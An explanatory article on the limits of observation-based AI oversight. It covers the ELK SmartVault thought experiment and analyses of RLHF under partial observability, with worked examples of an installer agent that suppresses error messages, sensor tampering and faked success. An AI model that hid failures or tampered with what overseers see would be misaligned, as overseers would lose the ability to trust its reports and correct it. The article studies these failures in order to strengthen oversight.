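# Harms that can never be observed and whether they leave a gap in AI oversight

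## Oversight by observation and what undetectable means

Observation-based oversight is the practice of training, selecting or correcting an AI system only by what people can see of its results. Such oversight cannot distinguish between outcomes that look the same. For example, a camera in a vault might show a diamond on a pedestal both when the diamond is there and when a thief has taken it and rigged the camera to show the same image forever. Someone who grades the vault's security system by the footage would give it the same grade in both cases, and if nobody ever learns of the theft, no later grade will correct the first. This holds for a loss of any size, even a catastrophe, as long as everything people see stays the same.

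Few people dispute this as a point of logic, but opinions differ on whether it matters in practice. Such outcomes may be so contrived that no real system would ever bring one about. Or a system that searches hard enough for high scores may end up producing them.

### How observations become a score

The best-known form of observation-based oversight is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025) describes three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect people's preferences between outputs and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that predicts what people would prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher with the reward model. RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on text. Another part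 is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. Automatic checks are also limited to observations, because they can score only the input they receive. The same limit applies to simple selection, as when a company tries ten versions of a product and ships the one with the best reviews.

The overseer is the person or group whose judgement of the observations sets the score. Let $h$ be a history, meaning everything that happens in the world from start to finish, and let $O(h)$ be everything the overseer ever observes of it. If the score depends on observations alone, it is a function $f(O(h))$. So whenever $O(h) = O(h')$, the two histories get the same score, and the gap in oversight is that training does not discourage the worse one.

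For RLHF, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what $f$ is. In their model the overseer compares two histories without seeing either in full. From the observations the overseer forms a belief about what happened, works out how good things are on average under that belief, and tends to pick the better-looking history, more reliably the bigger the difference. Given unlimited comparisons, and observations that follow from the state of the world without any randomness, training recovers this score, up to a constant:

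$$G_{\text{obs}}(h) = \sum_{h'} B(h' \mid O(h))\, G(h')$$

Here $G(h')$ is the true value of a history $h'$, and $B(h' \mid O(h))$ is the probability the overseer assigns to $h'$ after seeing $O(h)$. The right-hand side depends on the actual history $h$ only through $O(h)$.

Suppose, for illustration, that a safe diamond is worth 10 and a stolen one −100, and that an overseer who sees the diamond on camera is 99 percent sure it is there. Both histories then score 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. An overseer who is only 90 percent sure gives both −1, so more suspicion lowers the two scores equally without separating them.

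The one exception, which Lang and colleagues call unrealistic, is an overseer who knows exactly how the system behaves and reasons perfectly about its surroundings. If such an overseer knew that a system stole the diamond in half its runs, they would lower the score of every reassuring picture from that system, and the system's average score would be correct even though no single theft was ever visible. In practice, the overseer uses the scores to find out how the system behaves, so they don't have this knowledge in advance.

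Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves the result for any agent, not only human judges. Whatever an agent computes from its perceptions takes the same value on any two inputs it cannot tell apart. The proof is one line of substitution. It applies equally to a person, a language model that grades another model, and a monitor that raises flags. Replacing the judge therefore helps only if the new judge can distinguish inputs that the old one could not.

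Baum, Binkytė and Jahn (2026), in *Norms at a Price*, make a corresponding point about policies, the rules by which systems pick their actions. If two policies behave identically on every episode that anyone scores, the training objective gives them the same value and every update computed from those episodes is the same. How a policy behaves on other episodes then depends on inductive bias, a training method's built-in tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Here the difference is hidden in episodes that nobody scores, whereas in the vault the overseer scores the episode but misses part of it.

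All of these statements are about missing pressure. None of them implies that training pushes a system toward the stolen diamond.

### The SmartVault

The vault comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI alignment research group. The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and actuators that can work together to stop even a sophisticated robbery. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to run the actuators, so an AI system runs them.

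The core of that system is the predictor, which takes in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and outputs the footage the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. People judge the predicted footage, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and a search procedure picks the actions whose predicted footage is rated best. Some of these plans are simple enough for a person to follow, such as closing a door, but many are far too complicated. A complicated plan that ends with a diamond on camera might have protected the diamond, replaced it with a fake, or involved sensor tampering, which means interfering with what produces the observations to make them look good.

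The report offers one reason for hope, which is that the predictor seems to have the information people lack. Its computation must somehow reflect the hack for it to predict correctly what a hacked camera will show. If people could get that information, they could reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting a model to report information it has but does not show in its visible output.

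The obvious first attempt is to add a reporter, a component that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. People cannot give correct answers for the hard cases, so they train the reporter on easy ones. They let a weak AI run the vault. Its attempts at tampering are crude and easy to see, so people can label what happened correctly. They then hope that the reporter will keep answering truthfully when a stronger AI takes over.

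To see what could go wrong, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which. The two networks need not have the same variables. The predictor's might record what occupies each point in space, while the person's has one variable for the diamond's whereabouts, with values like "inside the vault" and "in the robber's pack". Training could then produce either of two reporters:

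- The honest reporter (ARC's "direct translator") translates the predictor's own knowledge into the person's terms. It goes through the points in space, finds the diamond and says where it is.
- The human simulator takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor. It works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

In the easy cases, a person would correctly conclude what happened, so the honest reporter and the human simulator answer every training question alike. They therefore have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces. They differ only where the footage would fool a person, and those are the cases people wanted a reporter for. The training data contains no such cases, because people wrote the labels. If a labeller makes a mistake, the human simulator copies it, while the honest reporter's correct answer is counted as an error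 and raises its loss.

People built the reporter to reveal what the camera misses, but they trained it on what they could see through the camera, so the gap reappears in the reporter's training. Christiano and colleagues think it is not obvious whether training would find the human simulator. That uncertainty is enough for them to reject the method, because they want one that works in the worst case. Their argument does not estimate how likely the failure is.

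### Four grades of undetectability

The word "undetectable" covers situations that differ a good deal in how much trouble they make.

| Grade | How long the harm looks like success | In the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen during evaluation | Until the overseer has given the score | The owner discovers the fake a year later, when she tries to sell it |
| Unseen until correction is impossible | Until the point of no return, after which finding out no longer lets people put things right | The owner discovers the fake after the thief has cut up the real stone |
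| Never seen in fact | For ever, given the checks people actually make | Nobody opens the vault, though a jeweller would have spotted the fake in a minute |
| Not revealable by any check | For ever, whatever checks people could have made | Every test open to anyone comes out as it would for a real diamond |

Two outcomes are observationally identical if they give the overseer the same observations at every time. A harm that is hidden only during evaluation is therefore not observationally identical to a harmless outcome. The episode gets a wrong score at first, but once the evidence arrives, developers can rescore it and retrain the system. If the evidence arrives after the point of no return, people learn of the harm too late to act. Forever-undetectable harm, which people never discover, covers the last two rows of the table.

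The difference between those two rows lies in checks that nobody made. Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, a follow-up to the 2021 report, describes one hope that rests on this difference: if an AI system tampers with one sensor, people might deploy others, or run experiments, and notice that something is off. They don't have to check every time. The overseer from the earlier example, who is 99 percent sure of the footage, could open the vault on one day in ten, chosen at random, and judge by the camera on the rest. The real diamond would then score 9.01 on average and the stolen one −1.99, so training would push against stealing, even though a particular theft may by luck never be noticed. The gap in its strict form therefore requires a harm that the overseer's way of checking had no chance of catching, not just one that happens to go unseen.

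Researchers disagreed from the start about whether anything belongs in the bottom row. In the comments under *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center post that announced the work, Mark Xu wrote that it can be unambiguous whether a room contains a diamond even if a fake, or tiny robots filtering what people see, make it unclear whether anyone could detect it. Ramana Kumar, another researcher, replied that these looked to him like the same ambiguity. He argued that if the fact is clear, some observation should settle it, such as one made after disabling the robots. Christiano answered that counterexamples are easy to construct. In a simple toy universe whose workings we fully understand, we can say for certain whether the diamond stayed put, and also that no sequence of actions by the people inside would let them find out.

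Christiano's example shows that the idea is coherent but leaves open whether our own universe contains such cases. The answer depends on a point Kumar had already noticed, that some observations may be out of reach because people cannot carry out the step they require. A human inspector who walks into the vault is a kind of sensor too, and the situation that most worries Christiano and colleagues is one where the AI system incapacitates the inspector and writes the report itself. Physics allows that check, but the people in that situation cannot complete it. "Any check people could have made" therefore has to mean any check people could complete in their actual situation, against whatever is opposing them. On that reading, the cases in the bottom row are much less exotic than a toy universe suggests.

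None of this should depend on vague concepts. Christiano and colleagues count quickly swapping the diamond for a fake as a central case of undetectable robbery. Replacing its atoms one at a time with new carbon atoms over many years is a borderline case, because it is unclear whether anyone has stolen anything.

### Do they exist, would an optimizer prefer them, could it reach them

An optimizer is any process that searches for high-scoring behaviour, whether the training procedure or a trained system making plans. The gap is dangerous only if some harmful outcomes look like success forever, an optimizer prefers them to good outcomes, and it can reach them. An argument can establish one of these conditions and fail to establish the others.

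Whether undetectable harms exist depends largely on how strictly "undetectable" is defined. Many harms go unseen only because nobody makes the check that would reveal them. The claim that some harms could not be revealed by any check is much stronger. Xu argued in the Alignment Research Center thread that for some tampering there would be no experiment that people could both understand and use to expose it. Kumar did not yet believe that such tampering exists, reasoning that beliefs about which world we are in have to make some difference to what we expect to experience.

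If two outcomes get equal scores, the scores give a system no reason to prefer either one. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, a post on the same problem, compares two faked versions of the diamond that differ only on sensors outside a planner's score, and the planner is indifferent between them. A preference would have to come from something else, possibly a goal the system already has. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) models an AI that can comply, defect or pretend, where the evaluator cannot tell pretending from complying. A misaligned AI in this model never complies because it gains more from pretending, but the model assumes the bad goal from the outset.

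Task difficulty can favour faking success even without such a goal. When a task is hard, the realistic alternative to a faked success is often an honest result that visibly falls short. The fake then scores higher instead of tying. Lang and colleagues use the term "deceptive inflation" for behaviour that makes the overseer overestimate how well things went.

The difficulty of undetectable tampering also determines whether an optimizer could find a way to do it. One commenter in the Alignment Research Center thread argued that a search would have no reason to find a tampered state, because reward depends only on observations, so tampering earns nothing extra, and the path to it is presumably very narrow. Someone replied that faking success stays about equally hard whatever the task, while real success gets harder as tasks become more ambitious, so at some point faking becomes easier. The commenter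 accepted this for hard tasks, having pictured a diamond that starts out safe and only has to stay safe. The person who replied later granted that tampering which never gives any signal "seems pretty unrealistic", and that people should find more realistic kinds much easier to catch. The claim that faking stays equally hard is far more believable for a fake that only has to last until the overseer gives a score than for one that has to last forever.

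## A software installer that hides its error messages

A faked success can outscore an honest result when the honest result visibly falls short. Lang and colleagues show how this happens in an example kept simple enough that a reader can calculate every score by hand. An AI agent installs graphics drivers on a user's computer and may then install CUDA, Nvidia's software for general computing on graphics cards. The CUDA installation sometimes fails. The overseer sees only a log of what the commands print.

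Once the drivers are installed, the agent can install CUDA normally, which logs either a success message or an error. It can also add `2>/dev/null` to the command, which discards error messages, so a success is still logged but a failure is not. Or it can stop after the drivers and log nothing about CUDA. An overseer who finds no entry about CUDA therefore can't tell whether the agent never tried to install it, or tried, failed and suppressed the error.

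Training reinforces whichever command has the best average score, and which command scores best depends on how the overseer interprets a log with no error messages. The agent has no motive to deceive anyone in this setting.

### How a belief about silence becomes a score

Lang and colleagues collect the overseer's beliefs in a matrix $B$. It has a row for each log the overseer might see and a column for each history that might have happened. Each entry is the probability the overseer gives to that history after seeing that log, so every row adds up to 1. With the true values $G$ written as a column, the product $BG$ lists how good each log looks, and the score $G_{\text{obs}}$ from before becomes

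$$G_{\text{obs}}(h) = (BG)(O(h))$$

The same policy can lead to different histories by luck, so its true value $J$ and its apparent value $J_{\text{obs}}$ are averages over the histories it produces:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \pi}[G(h)], \qquad J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \pi}[G_{\text{obs}}(h)]$$

With unlimited comparisons and deterministic observations, as before, RLHF selects the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$. So does direct preference optimization, a popular variant that trains on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

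The following numbers are illustrative and leave out the drivers. The installation succeeds half the time, and the overseer believes there is a 20 percent chance that a silent log means a hidden failure.

| History | True value | Log | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA works | 6 | Success message | 6 |
| CUDA fails, error shown | −5 | Error message | −5 |
| No attempt | 0 | Silent | −1.2 |
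| CUDA fails, error hidden | −6 | Silent | −1.2 |

With the histories in that order, the matrix is

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.8 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the bottom row gives a silent log the value 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2. Averaging over successes and failures then gives the value of each policy.

| Policy | True value $J$ | Apparent value $J_{\text{obs}}$ |
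|---|---|---|
| Install, show errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install, hide errors | 0 | 2.4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | −1.2 |

Showing errors is the best policy, but training selects hiding them. The two policies score the same when the installation works, but when it fails, hiding the errors scores −1.2 instead of −5.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues prove that whenever RLHF goes wrong in this way, the failure takes at least one of two forms. To define these forms, they separate the overseer's mistakes into overestimates and underestimates. The overestimation error of a history is the amount by which its apparent value exceeds its true value, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is defined the same way with the two values swapped. The averages of these errors under a policy $\pi$ are $\overline{E}^+(\pi)$ and $\overline{E}^-(\pi)$.

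A policy shows deceptive inflation, relative to a reference policy, if it has a higher $\overline{E}^+$ and a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$, which means that the overseer overrates it more and it looks better. It shows overjustification if it has a lower $\overline{E}^-$ and a lower $J$, which means that the overseer underrates it less but it is actually worse. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student spending a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

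Their Theorem 4.5 assumes deterministic observations. Take a policy that is best by $J_{\text{obs}}$ but not by $J$, and compare it with one that is best by $J$ but not by $J_{\text{obs}}$. The first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof rests on an identity that follows directly from the definitions:

$$\overline{E}^+(\pi) - \overline{E}^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

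The policy that RLHF selects looks better than the true optimum but is worse, so the right-hand side is larger for it. It must therefore have more overestimation or less underestimation than the optimum. In the illustration, all of the error is overestimation. Half the time, the overseer sees −1.2 when the true value is −6. That is an error of 4.8, so the average overestimation is 2.4.

According to *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a worse policy can score higher than a better one only if the evaluation overestimates it by more, and the extra overestimate is at least as large as the loss in true value. Hiding errors loses 0.5 in true value but adds 2.4 to the overestimate, so it easily meets this condition.

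The theorem describes what a failure of RLHF looks like, but doesn't imply that RLHF will fail. "Deceptive" refers to the overseer's errors, not to intentions. An overrated policy isn't necessarily bad. Lang and colleagues construct cases where the best available action looks better than it is, and others where a poor choice looks worse than it is. The theorem covers harms that look better than the honest result, but not those that look equally good. It doesn't apply if the truly best policy is also among the best-looking ones, as when the overseer can't distinguish a safe diamond from a perfect fake.

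Overjustification is easiest to see in a second scenario, where the agent installs Python and then possibly NumPy, a library for numerical work. The ordinary NumPy command prints something only if it fails, so a silent log might mean success. Adding the `--verbose` option proves that the installation worked, but fills the log with output the overseer would rather not read. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time and the extra output carries a penalty of 1. If the overseer thinks there is more than a 30 percent chance that a silent log means NumPy is installed, RLHF selects an agent that skips the installation and gets credit for it anyway. Below 30 percent, it selects an agent that uses verbose logging. RLHF never selects the quiet installation, which is the best option, whatever probability the overseer assigns.

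### Suspicion as a substitute for sight

The overseer of the CUDA installation can remove the agent's incentive to hide failures without observing anything more. If the overseer believes with probability $q$ that a silent log conceals a failure, the expected score of a silent log is $-6q$. When $q$ exceeds 5/6, this falls below −5, the score of a visible failure, so hiding a failure scores worse than showing it. Lang and colleagues derive the general threshold $5/(5+r)$, where $r$ is how much worse the overseer considers a hidden failure than a visible one, so an overseer who minds concealment more needs less suspicion to deter it.

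Extra suspicion did not help in the vault example, but it can help here because the installer can let the error appear instead of hiding it. Suspicion works when honest behaviour has some visible form that the overseer can score separately.

Lang and colleagues checked the threshold by training simulated agents under a range of penalties and beliefs. In the CUDA scenario, the agents switched from hiding errors to showing them exactly where the formula predicts. In the NumPy scenario, the results matched the formula for all but four combinations of penalty and belief. The simulated overseer followed the model's equations, so these results confirm the algebra but don't show whether real people judge logs this way.

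Suspicion can also penalize agents that rightly do nothing. In Lang and colleagues' example, installing the drivers is worth 1, a working CUDA another 10, and a failure −5. Trying to install CUDA is then worthwhile only if it succeeds more than a third of the time. Suppose it succeeds one time in ten, $r$ is 1, and the overseer is 90 percent sure that silence conceals a failure. Stopping after the drivers is worth 1, but the overseer values it at −4.4. A fully logged attempt is worth −2.5 on average, and the overseer values it correctly. RLHF therefore selects the attempt, which is overjustification because the agent gives up 3.5 in real value to show that it is hiding nothing.

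Making the overseer less suspicious of silence doesn't fix this case. If the agent tries the installation with errors hidden and fails, the log is the same as if it had stopped, and if it succeeds, the log shows a success. Trying therefore always looks better than stopping, as long as the installation has some chance of working. So when that chance is below a third, no belief about silence leads RLHF to the right policy. Lang and colleagues also give an example where no pattern of preferences would do so. Two actions usually end in states that look alike, but the better one occasionally ends in a third state that looks different. If the overseer's choices favour the shared appearance, RLHF favours the other action, which always produces it. If they favour the third state, RLHF favours a third action that always leads there.

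*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) proves that a person who knows an assistant's policy and how the environment works can form accurate probabilities about the world even while the assistant interferes with what they see. Interference makes them less certain but doesn't bias them. If the overseer's suspicion in the installer example is accurate in this way, the agent's incentive to hide errors is unstable. When the agent always tries and hides its errors, every silent log is a hidden failure. An accurate overseer is certain of this, so hiding no longer benefits the agent. If the agent then stops hiding errors, every remaining silent log comes from an agent that didn't try. The overseer's accurate probability of a hidden failure drops to zero, and hiding benefits the agent again.

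So accurate beliefs on the overseer's part aren't enough to keep the agent honest. The overseer has to keep scoring silence harshly after the hiding has stopped, when its suspicion is no longer true. A fixed rule does this more simply than a belief, for instance "a log with no entry about CUDA scores −5.5, whatever the reason". Many workplaces have similar rules, such as refusing to reimburse expenses without a receipt. The rule does the most harm where doing nothing is often right.

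Penalizing an assistant for suppressing observations can also penalize help. Emmons and colleagues show that even an assistant that fully shares a person's goals may have reason to suppress an observation. It may do so to communicate something only it knows. It may also do so to make a decision easier, because some people make more mistakes when they have complete information. A missing log entry is therefore weaker evidence of bad behaviour than it first appears, at least for assistants that do more than install software.

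### A later check that sometimes finds the failure

In practice, someone will eventually try to run a program that needs CUDA, which may reveal a hidden failure. Suppose a later check finds the failure with probability $c$, and the overseer then corrects its score to −6. Otherwise the −1.2 stands. A hidden failure now scores $-1.2 - 4.8c$ on average, and the policy of hiding errors scores $2.4 - 2.4c$. Showing errors still scores 0.5, so hiding scores higher as long as $c$ is below about 0.79. If the overseer trusts the log a little more after a check finds nothing, that threshold rises to about 0.83.

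That is a demanding check, but a harsher punishment can make up for a weaker one. If the overseer scores a discovered failure at $-F$ instead of −6, hiding stops paying once

$$c > \frac{3.8}{F - 1.2}$$

With $F = 100$, a check that catches 4 percent of hidden failures is enough, and with $F = 1000$, 0.4 percent is enough. As long as people catch some fakes, a harsher punishment can make up for a lower detection rate. Permanent concealment differs in kind from concealment that sometimes fails, because at $c = 0$ the overseer never applies the punishment, so no value of $F$ is large enough.

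This holds only for punishments that depend on discovery. An overseer can also decide that hidden failures are terrible and mark down every silent log. If it suspects a hidden failure with 20 percent probability and values one at −26, it values a silent log at −5.2, and hiding is the worse choice even at $c = 0$. But this is the suspicious overseer again, which also penalizes agents that had good reason to do nothing.

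Two papers from 2026 contain the same arithmetic in more general form. In one, Li and colleagues add a monitor, a second model that reads the complete record of what the agent did and flags any deception it finds. A verifier checks each flag, and the agent loses points for those it confirms. They prove that, with a perfect verifier, agents end up honest if the expected penalty for every deceptive policy exceeds the extra amount by which the evaluation overrates that policy. This condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. In the installer example, it requires an average penalty above 2.4, although anything above 1.9 would make hiding the errors the worse choice. The result still holds when the verifier makes moderate errors, and in trials with small language models the method cut the use of forbidden tools in a search task to almost nothing.

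The monitor works because it sees more than the overseer does. This would solve the installer case completely, since the record contains the command that discards the errors. But if a harm leaves no trace in the record, the monitor has nothing to cite, so the expected penalty is zero and no multiplier can raise it.

*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) models an agent that maximizes $r(a) - \lambda d(a)$, its reward minus the probability of detection weighted by $\lambda$. It assumes that more reward always requires a higher risk of detection, at a rate that never falls, so a larger $\lambda$ pushes the agent toward smaller gains. A high-reward hack with $d(a) = 0$ would violate this assumption, because the agent could collect the reward without risk and $\lambda$ would not affect its decision. The assumption seems reasonable for cheating on research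 tasks, where bigger claims invite more scrutiny, but it excludes permanent concealment.

Later checks that feed back into training deter crude concealment, but they also favour durable fakes among those that remain. The average score of hiding is $2.4 - 2.4c$, which rises as $c$ falls, so an agent trained with later checks does better the longer its concealment survives them. Without any later check, a fake that lasts a century scores no better than one that lasts only until the overseer has given the score. The size of this effect depends on how hard durable concealment is for the agent compared with producing a working installation.

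It also depends on how much of the agent's work anyone checks. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) adapt a classic result from economics, in which employees shift effort toward whatever their employer measures. They prove that an optimized agent with limited resources puts too little effort into the aspects of quality that its evaluation doesn't cover. They argue that coverage shrinks as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need separate checking. Suppose each tool and each pair of tools needs one check, and developers can run five checks per tool. With 10 tools they cover 50 of 55 aspects, and with 100 tools they cover 500 of 5,050, or about a tenth.

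The weaker step in the argument is the inference that more tools lead to less coverage. It assumes that each aspect takes separate effort to evaluate, but a single test of the finished product can expose faults in many interactions at once. For example, running one CUDA program tests the drivers, the installation and how they fit together. Neglect is also a milder problem than concealment, since an agent that puts little effort into an unmeasured aspect has no need to make it look good.

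### Correcting for what the overseer believes

Everything so far assumes that developers treat the overseer's preferences as if the overseer had seen everything. They could instead try to correct for the overseer's limited view. If they know the overseer thought the agent hadn't tried when praising a silent log, they can treat it as praise for not trying.

Theorem 5.2 of Lang and colleagues sets the limit of this approach. It assumes that developers know the belief matrix exactly, that the overseer chooses in the way the model describes, and that there are enough comparisons to pin down every choice probability. It does not need deterministic observations. The feedback then determines the true values $G$ up to a constant, which doesn't matter, and up to what they call the ambiguity:

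$$\ker B \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$$

The kernel of $B$ contains every change to the values of histories that leaves the apparent value of every log the same. The matrix $\Gamma$ turns rewards for single states into values for whole histories, so its image contains all the values that such rewards can produce. The ambiguity consists of the changes that are in both the kernel of $B$ and the image of $\Gamma$. If zero is the only such change, the feedback is enough to determine what the overseer wants. Otherwise, no amount of further feedback of the same kind is enough.

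In the illustration, the developer can learn only one thing from feedback on the silent log, which is that 0.8 times the value of not trying plus 0.2 times the value of a hidden failure equals −1.2. The true values, 0 and −6, fit this equation, but so do −2 and +2. A developer who settled on the second pair would conclude that the overseer likes hidden failures. Hiding errors would then appear to be worth 4 and showing them 0.5, so the corrected training would select hiding, even though the developer was right about the overseer's beliefs.

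Lang and colleagues find a similar ambiguity in their CUDA scenario. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so feedback determines only the average value of the two cases. An arbitrarily high reward for success with suppression is therefore compatible with every choice the overseer makes. In another of their examples, the worst action ranks first under some of the compatible values, and in a third, the correction can do worse than plain RLHF.

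Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four cases, with $r$ set to 1. A simulated overseer supplied exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of distinct histories. They fitted rewards to these probabilities with and without the belief matrix, then computed the best policy for the fitted rewards. All ten runs of each case gave the same policy.

| Scenario | Overseer's belief | Plain RLHF | RLHF corrected for beliefs |
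|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, succeeds 50% of the time | Silence is a hidden failure: 50% | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA, succeeds 10% of the time | Silence is a hidden failure: 90% | Tries, shows errors | Stops after the drivers (best) |
| NumPy, succeeds 50% of the time | Silence is a success: 90% | Skips NumPy | Installs quietly (best) |
| NumPy, succeeds 50% of the time | Silence is a success: 10% | Installs with verbose log | Installs quietly (best) |

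Plain RLHF failed in all four cases. The correction found the best policy in three, but it failed in the case that matters most for concealment, where an agent suppresses its errors. The two NumPy successes are solid because the ambiguity vanishes in those cases. In the CUDA success, the same ambiguity remains as in the failed case, and Lang and colleagues attribute the good result to luck.

The ambiguity sometimes vanishes unexpectedly. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, two hidden states look identical to an overseer who knows the system's policy, but the odds of each state depend on how long it takes for something recognizable to happen. A short delay and a long delay give two different equations, which together determine the two unknown values. Indirect traces can therefore replace direct observation. A harm that never affects anything the overseer sees, including the timing, gives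 no such equation.

Even where the ambiguity vanishes, nobody knows a real person's belief matrix. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the matrix cause only small errors in the inferred values, but the matrix needs an entry for every possible history of the world, and people don't think in complete histories. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces histories with features, such as "CUDA works" or "the agent hid an error". The overseer forms an impression of how far each feature is present and judges accordingly. The ambiguity disappears if the overseer's impressions of everything they are ever shown are varied enough that the true features of every possible history can be reconstructed by adding and subtracting those impressions.

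This allows a remedy that comparing ordinary logs does not. Lang and Forré let the observations include simulations that developers show to people to learn how they judge particular situations. In the illustration, developers could stage a hidden failure, tell the overseer what it is, and learn that the overseer values it at −6. The equation for silence then has one unknown left, the value of not trying, which comes out to 0. The overseer doesn't have to catch a real hidden failure, only to recognize one when somebody explains it.

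Lang and Forré also show that developers don't need the exact beliefs if their model is rich enough to represent them. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large AI models, but the idea is preliminary and they haven't tested it.

In both versions of the theory, the learning system still needs its own record of what happened in each case to apply the corrected values. The installer's failures are easy to record because the computer registers that a command failed even when the error message goes to `/dev/null`. But knowing that a hidden failure is worth −6 doesn't help with a harm that the learning system can't register either.

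## People replaced in front of working cameras

The installer's overseer knew what to worry about, because CUDA either works or doesn't, and anyone who learned of a hidden failure would agree that it was one. Footage of people is harder to judge, even for someone who knows everything that happened. Suppose a powerful AI system runs much of the world, and every camera shows people who look safe and seem to be living the lives they want. Many different histories could have produced that footage, and not all of them are bad.

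Christiano and colleagues list six that they would want to know about, each a step closer to the people themselves:

- The data doesn't come from the camera.
- The camera's light detectors have failed.
- The camera works, but it points at a moving picture of a person.
- It films automata that look human.
- It films real people, but they are actors with training in how to look happy.
- The original people are still there, but tiny computers control some of their neurons.

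A technician could discover the false data or the broken light detectors by inspecting the equipment. In the other four cases, the camera accurately records what is in front of it, so the technician would find nothing wrong with it.

### Asking why the scene looks normal

Nobody could list every possible fake in advance, so Christiano and colleagues ask only why the scene looks normal. The expected answer is a simple story in which the AI system met people's needs and kept them safe, they went on with their lives, and working sensors recorded it. A good reporter has to distinguish this story from every other history that would produce the same footage.

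Suppose a woman on camera looks the same as she did yesterday. The usual reason is that people don't change much in a day, but someone may have kidnapped her and replaced her with a double chosen for the resemblance. The reporter doesn't have to explain how the kidnapper did it, which might involve technology no person understands. It could even attribute the resemblance to chance, as long as it doesn't give the usual reason.

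The question is useful because a fake normally takes extra work. A moving picture could show almost anything, so it shows people going about their business only if someone deliberately made it look that way. Similarly, people whose neurons are under outside control could behave in all sorts of ways, so if they still behave normally, whatever controls the neurons must be imitating their normal behaviour. Nobody has to intend this, because the SmartVault's search procedure can produce the imitation by discarding every plan whose predicted footage looks wrong.

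Some fakes take no effort, though. A camera stuck on its last frame will keep showing a diamond on a pedestal, and the picture will look right as long as the lighting stays the same. The same fault would soon become obvious in footage of a family eating breakfast. Asking why the diamond looks unchanged still leads to the right answer, that the camera is stuck, so it is more reliable than looking for signs of effort.

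Extra work isn't always a sign of harm, either. Some people with Parkinson's disease have an electrode in the brain that suppresses their tremor. They look well on film partly because the device is working, and they are glad to have it. A reporter only needs to mention the device so that people can decide whether they mind.

All this assumes the reporter can tell a normal cause from an abnormal one when both produce the same footage. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers whether that is always possible.

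### The chair, the number 7 and the strawberry

Christiano and colleagues aim for narrow elicitation, which means getting the reporter to answer questions that people already understand and whose right answer would be clear to anyone who knew what was going on. They leave out disputes over definitions, and they accept that important events may happen that people have no way to ask about.

They try out this boundary on several border cases.

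| What people see | What they assume | What really happened | Should the reporter object? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says 7 | Chance | Tiny machines in his brain influenced a neuron | No |
| Alice asks Bob for the capital of France and he says Paris | He learned it in school | A machine in a hollowed-out part of his brain computed the answer | Yes |
| A chair looks the same as a minute ago | Nobody touched it | Someone swapped it for a lookalike | Yes |
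| A strawberry lies on a plate | It grew on a plant | An AI system made it from scratch | Only about where it came from |

Bob has machines in his brain in both cases, but people explain his two answers differently. Nobody expects a reason for the 7 beyond randomness, so Christiano and colleagues treat the machines like any other detail of brain chemistry that people don't understand. People explain "Paris" by referring to a real process in Bob's brain, his usual way of recalling and reporting facts, even though nobody knows exactly how it works. If a machine has taken over that process's role, the explanation is false.

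The chair case shows that the reporter can use people's concepts even if the AI system doesn't. The system might represent the world as constantly changing physical fields, with no lasting object that corresponds to a chair. If nobody touched the chair, the reporter should still report that it is the same chair, because that explains why it looks the same at 7:06 as at 7:05. If someone replaced it piece by piece during that minute, people could argue about whether it is still the same chair, but it would plainly be false to say that it looks the same because nothing happened to it. The same is true of the diamond whose atoms someone replaces over many years.

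People might disagree about which arrangements of atoms count as a strawberry. Christiano and colleagues avoid this dispute by asking about the strawberry's history. A strawberry made from scratch has a very unusual history, which the reporter might describe as "something beyond your ken happened". An ordinary strawberry came from a plant, which grew from a seed, which came from an earlier plant, and so on back to a plant that was alive before the AI system did anything unusual and that nobody doubts was a strawberry plant. Christiano and colleagues hope to trace people's thinking back through a series of ordinary changes in a similar way, to show that it is still working properly.

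### Hidden facts and strange worlds

In the Alignment Research Center thread, Ramana Kumar described two problems for people who label outcomes. The first is that a bad state may look like a good one, as in the vault example. The second is that the world may become so strange that labelers would need to think much harder about what the right label is. Better sensors could help with the first, but sensors wouldn't settle whether an object made from scratch is a strawberry.

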